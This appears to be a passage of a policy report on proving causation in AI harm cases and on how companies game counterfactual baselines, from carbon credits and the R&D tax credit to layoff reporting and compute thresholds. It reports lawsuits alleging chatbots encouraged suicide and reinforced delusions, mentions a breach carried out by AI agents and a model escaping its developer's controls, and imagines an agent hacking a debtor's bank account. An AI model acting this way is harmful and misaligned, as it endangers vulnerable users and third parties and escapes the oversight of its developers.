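It is tempting to read the last column as the chance that the exposure caused a particular person's harm. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out when that is correct. They define the probability of necessity, PN, as the chance that the harm would not have happened without the exposure, given that both occurred. Let p₁ be the rate of harm with the exposure and p₀ the rate without it. If the exposure raises the rate and there is no confounding, meaning that the exposed and unexposed groups were otherwise comparable, then

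(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

The left side is the attributable fraction, which is therefore a lower bound. The right side equals 100% whenever the harm is rare, so the hypothetical trial with success rates of 8% and 4% could only place the chance between 50% and 100%. For common outcomes the range can be narrower. If 80% of people succeed with a model and 40% without it, the relative risk is still 2, but the chance lies between 50% and 75%.

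The lower bound is exact only if the exposure never prevents the harm. That assumption is fair for asbestos but poor for a chatbot that talks with people in distress. Suppose 10 of 100,000 such people would die by suicide without a chatbot. With it, 4 of the 10 seek help and survive, but 4 others who would have lived die. The total is still 10, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero. Yet the chatbot caused 4 of the 10 deaths, and a trial that only compared death rates could not detect this.

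Even a good trial can mislead a court if its volunteers differ from the people who choose the product for themselves. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the attributable fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who choose the drug die, as do 28 of 1,000 who avoid it. Based on the trial, 1.4% of all patients, or 28 of these 2,000, would die if nobody took the drug. The people who avoided it already account for all 28 of those deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug, and it caused both deaths among them.

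The numbers are deliberately extreme, but the problem is realistic for AI. People who confide in a chatbot during a crisis may respond to it quite differently from volunteers assigned to use one in a study.

A court may not know whether the exposure happened. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) explains that the probability of causation must then be multiplied by the probability of exposure, given that the harm occurred. With a relative risk of 2.5 and a 70% chance that an attacker used the model, the 60% in the table falls to 42%. A deleted chat history could therefore decide a case that depended on statistics.

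### The doubling rule

A relative risk of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 50%, so many American courts have treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for proving causation with statistics. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes a 1982 case about swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, the vaccine more likely than not caused a vaccinated patient's illness. According to Schachtman Law, a federal appeals court held in 2009 that Texas law requires a doubling of risk.

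The first court's reasoning is sound if there is no confounding. Tian and Pearl call it conservative, since the probability of causation must exceed 50% whenever the relative risk exceeds 2. But a relative risk below 2 does not mean that the probability is below 50%. A relative risk of 1.4 means the probability is at least 29%, but it could be 80%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean decision about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that a relative risk below 2 cannot by itself show whether causation is more likely than not. Courts should weigh it with the other evidence.

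The doubling rule would probably have protected developers if a court had applied it to the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. The trial's pooled estimate is that the models multiplied success by 1.42, which gives an attributable fraction of about 30%, below the 50% that a doubling gives. The top of the estimate's interval, 2.62, gives 62%. The computer-based trial found a relative risk of about 3.4, which gives 71%, so the outcome of a case could depend on which trial the court used.

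Greenland and Robins have a deeper objection to the rule. They imagine 24 cases of leukemia within 20 years among soldiers exposed to radiation, when 18 would have been expected without it. The relative risk is 1.33 and the attributable fraction is 25%. If the radiation gave leukemia to 6 soldiers who would otherwise have stayed healthy, and had no effect on the rest, then 25% is the right probability that it caused any given soldier's leukemia. But the radiation might instead have made everyone's leukemia appear five years early, which would mean it harmed all 24, even though 18 of them would still have fallen ill within the 20 years.

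Both explanations fit the same totals, and studying more soldiers would not show which is right. Greenland and Robins call a case "etiologic" if the exposure played a part in it, and "excess" if it would not have occurred by the deadline without the exposure. The attributable fraction counts only the 6 excess cases. A law that grants compensation only if this fraction exceeds 50% is therefore biased against people whose harm the exposure brought forward.

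The distinction matters for AI because AI often speeds things up. If a model lets an attacker succeed in March instead of December, a count taken at the end of the year shows no excess attacks, even though the attack killed people months earlier than it otherwise would have. Displacement raises the same issue when AI ends a job two years before the employer would have closed the office.

In a reply to Greenland, Schachtman Law accepts that such objections may be true but argues that the person suing still has to prove them. If an exposure acts mainly at certain times or on certain people, researchers can study that subgroup and calculate its relative risk. This defense of the burden of proof is reasonable, and better timing data would help in some cases. But the subgroup's relative risk also counts only excess cases, so it can have the same bias.

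### Paying in proportion

A strict 50% cutoff also gives developers the wrong incentives. Suppose 100 people each lose $1 million after using a product, and the attributable fraction is the true probability that the product caused each loss. If the relative risk is 1.4, the product caused about 29 of the losses, but the developer pays nothing. If it is 2.5, the product caused 60, and the developer pays for all 100. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* calls the cutoff arbitrary when several causes may have produced one injury.

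The law could instead make the developer pay each person the full loss multiplied by the probability of causation, for a total of $29 million in the first case and $60 million in the second. *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation* cites a similar 1982 proposal, which would also have shifted the burden of proof to defendants, but adds that courts had not adopted such changes. Proportional payment would not resolve Greenland and Robins's objection, because someone would still have to choose whether to count only the excess cases or all the cases in which the product played a part.

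Shares are harder to set when causes work together. Suppose the risk of an attack is 1 in 1,000 without help, 2 in 1,000 with a model alone, 3 in 1,000 with a trained accomplice alone, and 10 in 1,000 with both. Removing the model would cut the risk from 10 to 3, so 70% of the risk is attributable to the model. Removing the accomplice would cut it from 10 to 2, so 80% is attributable to the accomplice. The two shares add up to 150%, and a victim who collected both would receive more than the loss. Greenland and Robins point out the same problem with asbestos and smoking.

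*Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* mentions one solution, Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. The model adds 1 to the risk if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, for an average of 4. The accomplice adds 2 or 8, for an average of 5. These averages and the original risk of 1 add up to the full 10, so the model's share is 40%. The arithmetic is consistent, but treating a software company the same way as a willing accomplice is a moral decision.

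### Market share and lost chances

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proving causation when proof was impossible through no fault of the injured person. The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumor. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay according to its market share unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

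This approach fits AI poorly for three reasons. First, chat logs or account records often identify the model, which makes market share unnecessary. Second, when they don't, as with an open-weight model on a private computer, models are seldom as alike as the DES pills. Suppose model A has 80% of downloads and answers 1% of dangerous requests, while model B has 20% and answers half of them. If users of both make such requests equally often, B gives about 93% of the dangerous answers, but a rule based on market share would hold A's developer liable for 80% of the harm. Third, *Sindell* helps to settle which company's product caused the harm, but not whether the attacker would have caused it without a chatbot, by relying on a textbook or their own skill.

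The loss-of-chance doctrine comes closer. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving lung cancer for five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so the ordinary rule would have given his family nothing. The Washington Supreme Court let the case proceed. Courts that accept this approach treat the lost chance as the injury and typically award that share of the full damages, here 14%.

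Not all courts accept it, and courts may also reject the statistics. Schachtman Law cites a 2012 appeals decision about a stroke patient and the clot-dissolving drug t-PA, in which the evidence of benefit did not meet the more-likely-than-not standard.

Loss of chance would apply most naturally to AI in cases of bad medical advice. If a chatbot told a user that an early symptom of cancer was harmless, a court could use doctors' survival figures to work out how much the delay reduced the user's chance of survival. But courts have mostly confined the doctrine to medical malpractice, where the doctor had a duty to protect the patient's chances, and a developer would deny having such a duty. In suicide cases, there are no comparable figures for how much a safer chatbot would have improved someone's chance of survival. To cover victims of an attack, courts would have to extend the doctrine even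 further, from patients to strangers.

### The words in the statutes

Lawmakers writing AI rules have mostly avoided a strict but-for test. California's SB 53 uses "materially contribute" without defining it, as the text from Counsel Stack shows. On an ordinary reading, two models that each gave an attacker enough help would both have contributed materially. The statute also covers incidents in which a model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, so the attacker's own choice can't be enough to exclude an incident.

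Other parts of the same statute use words that a court could read as stricter than material contribution. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, is reportable only if it "results in" death or bodily injury, and loss of control only if it is "causing" one of these. If thieves used a stolen model for a deadly attack they could have carried out with a free one, the developer might argue that the deaths did not result from the theft.

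This vagueness is a fairly small burden on developers, because SB 53 requires reports rather than compensation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but injured people can't sue under the statute. They have to rely on negligence or product liability law, which apply the ordinary tests of causation.

LawAI recommends making several events, such as a model's escape from its developer's controls, reportable whether or not they cause harm. Developers would not have to judge causation for those events. But LawAI's proposal would also require reports of any single death to which a model materially contributes within the law's risk categories, instead of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so developers would have to judge causation far more often.

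New York's legislature wrote a more detailed test into the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. When a person used a model to inflict harm, the developer would be responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of them, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. When the governor signed the act that December, she and legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with language modeled on SB 53. The June version would have given courts more guidance, but a developer could have avoided responsibility if any one of the three conditions was not met.

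The EU's AI Act has looser wording for incident reports, defining a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. LawAI applies this definition to the Hugging Face breach. An internal model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and the Act may not cover such models. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. Because an indirect role is enough, LawAI argues that Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident within the Act, and no one would have to establish whether the breach would have happened without Sol.

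Europe's main change to compensation rules is a new product liability directive that covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. They must also presume it if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that a causal link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. Its liability is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

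These presumptions help most when the company holds the evidence, and less when nobody knows what a user would have done without the chatbot, because the person suing may still have to show that a link is likely. The directive also does not cover claims based on carelessness rather than a defective product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for those, with its own presumption of causation, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

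The SAFE AI Act, proposed in the U.S. Congress, would focus liability on models that act in ways no one intended. The sponsors' November 2026 announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasized civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example of such an action. Cases like this avoid most of the problems with intervening acts, and the agents' logs may show exactly what they did.

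"Unintended" is also hard to apply, because the developer and the user may intend different things. If a user asks an agent to collect a debt and it hacks the debtor's bank account, neither the user nor the developer may have wanted that. If the user hinted at it, the developer could argue that the hack wasn't unintended, because the user wanted it. A model that carries out a user's harmful request exactly as asked might fall outside the rule altogether, although that is the danger most uplift trials try to measure.

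Other proposals would make developers easier to sue in general. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has written a model state bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would still have to prove that a frontier model caused the harm. The institute's second model bill would allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies. A court would first have to decide which companies were responsible.

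### Suicide and delusion cases

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide apply these tests to individual people. Statistics on deaths among users are little help, because at a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly the American figure, 14,000 of every 100 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. The families rely on transcripts instead.

Höfler (2005) notes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that the cause of a single case can rarely be identified, and gives as an exception a bullet that investigators can match to a gun. A chatbot transcript is weaker evidence. It shows what the chatbot told someone, and perhaps how the person's plans changed over several weeks, but not what the person would have done otherwise.

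In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI had earlier told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, then replaced this with an instruction to keep the conversation going. The earlier instruction is a shrewd baseline because it lets the family compare what happened with how ChatGPT used to behave, rather than with a world without chatbots.

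In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI used nearly every defense described above. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and pointed to the teenager's suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, which is a but-for argument. It blamed misuse and unforeseeable use, including his efforts to get around the safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The earlier suicidal thoughts show he was at risk, but not that he would have died that spring anyway. They also weaken the claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some to be suicidal. The repeated referrals are better evidence for OpenAI. But a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line and still make matters worse in the rest of the conversation, so a jury would have to weigh the whole exchange.

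Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant had a duty to prevent it or caused the state of mind that led to it. This rule was at issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. A mother in Florida alleged that her 14-year-old son had become dependent on one of these characters and was exchanging messages with it moments before his death. The company argued mainly that the Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

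In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and described its work on recognizing distress. The estate has to show that the son would not have killed her without ChatGPT's encouragement, and that his act does not break the chain of causation. These arguments support each other if the delusion came from ChatGPT, but both are harder to make if he was already delusional when he began using it.

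Eight states have chosen a route that avoids much of this. Their attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

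The eight suits rest on consumer protection law (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). In most states, an attorney general who seeks penalties under these laws must show that a business practice was deceptive or unfair, but not that it injured a particular person. Iowa, for example, can argue that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. It can support that claim with evidence from many users, without showing what any one of them would have done otherwise. The approach has worked against social media companies. The suits followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

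Penalties of this kind generally go to the state. A parent who wants compensation for a child's death still has to persuade a jury that a safer chatbot would have prevented it.

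## How regulated parties can influence the answer

A company usually knows more than its regulator about what would have happened without AI. An employer knows whether it had planned its layoffs before it bought the software, and a developer designs its own trials and decides which ones to publish. Carbon offset programs and the US research tax credit have relied on companies' knowledge in the same way for decades, with poor results. Researchers who checked a large sample of carbon credits estimated that fewer than one in six matched a real cut in emissions.

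### Favorable answers without false statements

A company can often get the answer it wants by choosing the comparison. Suppose an employer had 900 staff in 2019 and 1,200 in 2022, then introduced AI and now has 1,000. It has lost 200 jobs since 2022 but gained 100 since 2019, so an employer that wants to avoid a displacement tax will start the count in 2019. Similarly, a developer can make its model appear to add less by giving the control group in a trial an excellent manual. In one part of the computer-based biology trial, a single scientific paper may have erased the models' advantage.

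Small trials also favor a developer that hopes to find no effect. Suppose a model doubles novices' success at a task from 6.6% to 13.2%. Detecting that increase reliably takes about 320 people per group. With 50 per group, the chance of detecting it is about 20%. If the developer ran five such trials, on average four would find no significant effect, and it could publish only those four.

Most layoffs have several causes, so employers can choose which one to report. In New York, where no company reported automation in the first year, an employer that answers truthfully risks bad publicity and loses nothing by leaving the answer blank. Employers would have more reason to hide automation if reporting it cost them money. Under the state's proposed automation displacement act, an employer that laid off 100 workers earning $60,000 a year could owe them 90 days' pay, about $1.5 million in total,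 and could avoid paying it by blaming weak sales. Raising the stakes of a counterfactual trigger therefore tends to make employers' reports less accurate.

Employers can also spread layoffs over time to stay below a legal threshold, such as California's 50 layoffs in 30 days. The federal layoff law partly prevents this by adding up smaller layoffs over 90 days, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. Whether the law applies can therefore still depend on why each group of layoffs happened.

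Using a contractor can remove the displacement from the records. Suppose a bank closes its call center, dismisses 300 people and hires an outside company that answers the calls with a chatbot and 20 staff. The bank can truthfully report that it outsourced the work, and the contractor that it replaced nobody.

Congress guarded against a related tactic when it created the research tax credit, which rewards companies for increasing their research. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a report from Congress's audit office, explains that the law treats companies under common control as one taxpayer so that a group can't earn more credit just by moving research from one member to another. A similar rule for layoffs would cover a bank that moved its calls to a subsidiary, but not one that moved them to an independent contractor.

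### Blaming AI to please investors

Some companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role. Laying off 500 people because sales are falling is bad news for investors, but the same layoffs can look like a sign of efficiency if the company says AI now does the work. Representative Horsford has complained of this, saying that employers use AI as cover for layoffs. A company could even tell investors that AI is transforming the business while telling the state that economic conditions forced the cuts.

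Developers can face the same conflict. A developer preparing to sell shares may want investors to believe that AI is greatly speeding up its research, but want regulators to believe that the speed-up is below a threshold.

Errors in opposite directions might cancel out in a national total but still misclassify individual workers. Suppose AI causes 1,000 layoffs, employers hide 600 of them, and other employers blame AI for 600 layoffs it did not cause. The official count is still correct at 1,000. But if eligibility for retraining depended on the same reports, 600 of the 1,000 places would go to the wrong people, and 600 workers whom AI had displaced would get nothing.

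### Credits for wind farms that needed no help

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, industrialized countries could meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism gave projects one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided. Every credit depended on a counterfactual, because a project had to be "additional", meaning that it would reduce emissions below what they would have been without the credits.

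For a wind farm, officials compared the expected return on the investment with a benchmark. If the benchmark was 12%, a farm that would earn 11% a year without credits and 13% with them qualified, because investors would presumably have rejected it without the credits. A farm that would earn 12.5% without credits did not qualify. But the developer supplied the forecasts and could lower the 12.5% to 11% by predicting slightly less wind or slightly higher costs, and officials had no reliable way to check those predictions.

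Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested these claims without knowing any project's true finances. They compared 476 Indian wind farms that had qualified for credits with others built without them. If a farm built without credits in the same state and year was smaller, less windy and farther from the grid, the credited farm would very likely have gone ahead without credits too. For example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, qualified for credits. Ten miles away, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm in the same year without them, on a less windy site 3 miles farther from a substation.

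By this test, developers would very likely have built 257 of the 476 farms anyway, and those farms accounted for 52% of the approved credits. The true share may be higher, because the test catches only the most obvious cases. Calel and colleagues also calculate that choosing farms by lottery would almost certainly have wasted fewer credits. This result is less certain than the main finding. If developers would have built smaller versions of these farms without credits, a lottery would have done better only about 30% of the time.

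The researchers also matched 124 unsuccessful applications with wind farms that developers later built without credits. Those farms clearly didn't need the money, but this doesn't show how many other applicants gave up.

Officials and auditors were supposed to catch such cases. According to a US diplomatic cable that Calel and colleagues quote, India's national authority took the "project developer at his word". Outside verifiers, whom the developers chose and paid, endorsed nearly every application that a host country had approved. The program's board then accepted more than 95% of them, at an average of about five a day. Each false credit allowed a polluter elsewhere to emit an extra tonne, so the program could raise total emissions.

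The problem extends well beyond Indian wind farms. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects, which had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions. They estimate that less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

| Type of project | Credits matched by real reductions |
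|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction |

The overall figure may be somewhat too low, because Probst and colleagues counted the two insignificant results as zero when the real effects could be small. Independent researchers also disagree about individual projects. For the same 26 forest projects, one group's estimates imply that 10.5% of the credits were real and another's imply 18.5%, both far below what the developers claimed.

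A factory has no commercial reason to destroy HFC-23 unless someone pays it to, so it is easy to believe that the destruction would not have happened otherwise. A wind farm sells electricity and may be profitable without carbon credits. Layoffs are more like wind farms, because employers have many reasons to make them.

### Producing gas in order to destroy it

Even when payments clearly caused factories to destroy HFC-23, a waste gas, the factories could profit by producing extra gas and destroying it. Destroying the gas could cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked at more than €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

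Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found this pattern at Russian plants in Joint Implementation, a related program for countries with their own Kyoto targets. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that the plants' waste-gas production rose sharply between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. Three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. At the SF6 projects, waste-gas production reached up to 85 times the standard values climate scientists use.

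Schneider had already found clear evidence of the incentive in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011). Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Comparing periods with and without credits comes unusually close to observing how much the plants would have produced without the credits.

Some factories also raised production between 2001 and 2004, while officials were setting their baselines. Carbon Pulse describes a study which found that some projects received too many credits and others too few, and that these errors may have canceled out, leaving the total about right.

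An AI policy could create the same incentive. If a government paid employers to keep jobs that AI would otherwise replace, some would announce automation plans they never intended to carry out.

### A tax credit that undercut itself

Congress created the research tax credit in 1981 to pay for research that companies would not otherwise have done. Because nobody could observe what a company would have spent without the credit, Congress used its average research spending over the previous three years as the baseline. A company could subtract 25% of any spending above the baseline from its taxes. GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1996) notes that this design was flawed because extra spending in one year raised the baseline for later years.

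Suppose a company's research budget grows by $10 million a year and would reach $100 million this year. The table shows the effect of spending an extra $1 million this year only.

| Year | Planned spending | Baseline without the extra $1 million | Baseline with it | Change in credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $80 million | $80 million | +$250,000 |
| 2 | $110 million | $90 million | $90.33 million | −$83,333 |
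| 3 | $120 million | $100 million | $100.33 million | −$83,333 |
| 4 | $130 million | $110 million | $110.33 million | −$83,333 |

The company gains $250,000 now and loses all of it over the next three years, so its only benefit is having the money sooner. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth about $43,000, or 4.3 cents per extra dollar of research instead of the advertised 25 cents. GAO estimated from tax records that the actual benefit between 1981 and 1985 was 3 to 5 cents. The credit cost the government $7 billion over those years and produced $1 billion to $2.5 billion of additional research, according to GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989).

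The credit could even discourage research by a company below its baseline. Extra spending would earn no credit that year and would reduce later credits by raising the baseline, so the company would do better to wait. An AI rule that measured job losses against an employer's own average headcount could discourage hiring in the same way, because each new employee would raise the baseline and make a later cut look larger.

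In 1989, Congress replaced the rolling baseline with one based on each company's ratio of research to sales from 1984 to 1988. This restored the incentive, but the baseline became outdated. By 2005, about 71% of claimants had baselines so low that a legal minimum applied instead. GAO found that more than half of the credit these companies earned was a windfall for research they would have done anyway. Many companies also lacked the 1980s records they needed to support their claims.

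Companies claiming the federal research tax credit can now choose between the older formula and a newer one with a rolling baseline. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, concludes that the credit has failed to reward only additional research and does no better at this than a flat subsidy for all research would.

### French firms with 49 employees

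Companies also game thresholds that regulators can observe. In France, many labor rules apply once a firm has 50 employees, including a duty to set up a council that represents the staff. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, found that French firms clustered just below that limit between 1995 and 2007.

"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that the French labor rules that start to apply at 50 employees impose a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. For a firm with 50 employees earning €40,000 each, that would be €46,000 a year, more than the salary of the fiftieth employee. A firm with 49 employees may therefore turn down work or use contractors to avoid hiring one more person. An AI developer could likewise keep a training run just below a compute threshold.

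Anyone with the employment records can see this kind of gaming, because too many firms have 49 employees, and economists can estimate what the limit costs. If employers blame weak sales for layoffs that AI caused, no comparable pattern appears, because nobody has a list of the true causes. Employers also lose almost nothing by changing the stated reason for a layoff, whereas firms that stay small lose business.

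### How well the remedies have worked

Outside measurement has failed when the measurer depended on the company being measured. One carbon verifier reportedly encouraged companies to find "innovative" ways to qualify. Government oversight has also failed when governments had an interest in approving projects. Under Joint Implementation, host countries could approve projects with little international supervision. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin estimate in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (2015) that about three-quarters of the program's credits probably did not represent additional emissions cuts.

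American tax examiners have been much tougher. For each tax year from 2000 to 2003, they recommended changes that would have cut large companies' research credits by 16.5% to 27.1%, according to GAO. Examiners do not work for the companies and can demand their records. But they check what a company spent and whether it counts as research. They do not judge what the company would have spent without the credit, because the law uses a formula instead.

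An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports changing who pays. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In a 2013 paper, they reported that these auditors were more truthful than auditors hired by the factories, and that the factories they audited polluted less. An AI regulator could charge every developer a fee and choose the trial teams itself. The teams would also need guaranteed access to evidence and the right to publish it. METR could not publish freely, because Anthropic could redact its findings.

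Better records can replace some of the guesswork. Probst and colleagues report that, among cookstove projects, the method that metered stove or fuel use had the lowest risk of granting too many credits. Other methods relied partly on surveys, in which people may say what they think the project developer wants to hear. Usage logs could similarly show which tasks a company's staff had given to AI. But these records can't show what would have happened otherwise, such as how much wood a household would have burned without the new stove or whom the company would have employed without AI.

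The older programs offer only indirect evidence about registered study plans. Carbon developers had to file project documents before they could earn credits, but they often chose favorable data and assumptions for them. The Russian plants changed their documents after the projects had begun. A registry for uplift trials would therefore need more than a filing date. It could require a minimum number of participants and a specified baseline, list every trial so that unpublished ones were visible, and have someone other than the developer approve changes. The trials with 50 people per group would then be rejected at registration, before anyone could cite their results.

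Standardized baselines prevent a company from choosing its own comparison, but they can attract the wrong participants. California's forest program often used the average carbon stored per hectare in a region. If that average is 100 tonnes, an owner whose forest holds 130 can join and earn credits for 30 tonnes per hectare without changing anything, while a neighbor whose forest holds 70 stays out. Owners who joined California's program had logged less than average for decades.

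This selection happens because joining is voluntary. A mandatory rule would cover both owners, so their 30-tonne errors in opposite directions would cancel out, though each owner would still get the wrong result. Standardized baselines are therefore more promising for mandatory AI rules than they were for carbon credits, provided that companies cannot choose among several baselines, as claimants of the research credit can.

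Regulators can also judge whole types of projects instead of each project separately. Verra and the Gold Standard, two private crediting programs, excluded wind power in most countries after criticism that it was rarely additional. But newer programs such as the Global Carbon Council still accept it, so developers can apply there instead. Reforms can come too late. The UN program revised its rules for HFC-23, but most factories never used the new rules because demand for credits had collapsed and they had stopped issuing them.

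Carbon markets hardly tested penalties for verifiers. Calel and colleagues quote a 2008 study that found "no record of punishing verifiers for misconduct". A year later, an independent organization graded the four main verifiers on a scale from A to F and gave them one D, one E and two Fs.

A penalty deters a company only if it exceeds the gain from misreporting divided by the chance of getting caught. In the New York example, an employer that saves $1.5 million by misreporting and has a 5% chance of getting caught would expect to gain unless the penalty exceeded $30 million. At the proposed maximum of $10,000 a day, the penalty would take more than eight years to reach that amount.

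An employer that misstates why it laid people off is unlikely to be caught, because an investigator can rarely prove what it would have done without AI. The investigator can much more easily prove that the employer lied about when it signed a software contract, which positions it expected the software to eliminate, or what it told investors. A law could require employers to report these facts and penalize false answers. A company that had told investors AI replaced 300 people would then find it hard to convince the state that weak sales were the only reason for the layoffs.

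## How compute and capability thresholds compare

The main attraction of compute thresholds is that a developer has little room to argue about how many calculations it used to train a model, whereas an employer can blame almost any layoff on weak sales. California's SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. Under the criteria it must apply, developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether a definition covers them. The answer should also be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to verify it. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

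Compute does fairly well by these standards. But a trigger should also track harm closely, be hard to avoid and cost little to measure. Compute has become a weaker guide to harm. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which puts those models below California's threshold. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but nobody can run them until a model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

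### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by predicting tokens, the short pieces of text that its software reads. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

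Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's line of 10^25 but well under half of California's 10^26.

A regulator can check the figure against the reported chip time. Meta reported using about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, which is typical, they performed about 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by less than a fifth, which would matter only for a model very close to a threshold.

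Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold. Someone who counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold. Developers know these numbers before training starts, but many keep them secret, so outsiders often have to guess.

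### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. The AI Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk, but the company can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply, and the company can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

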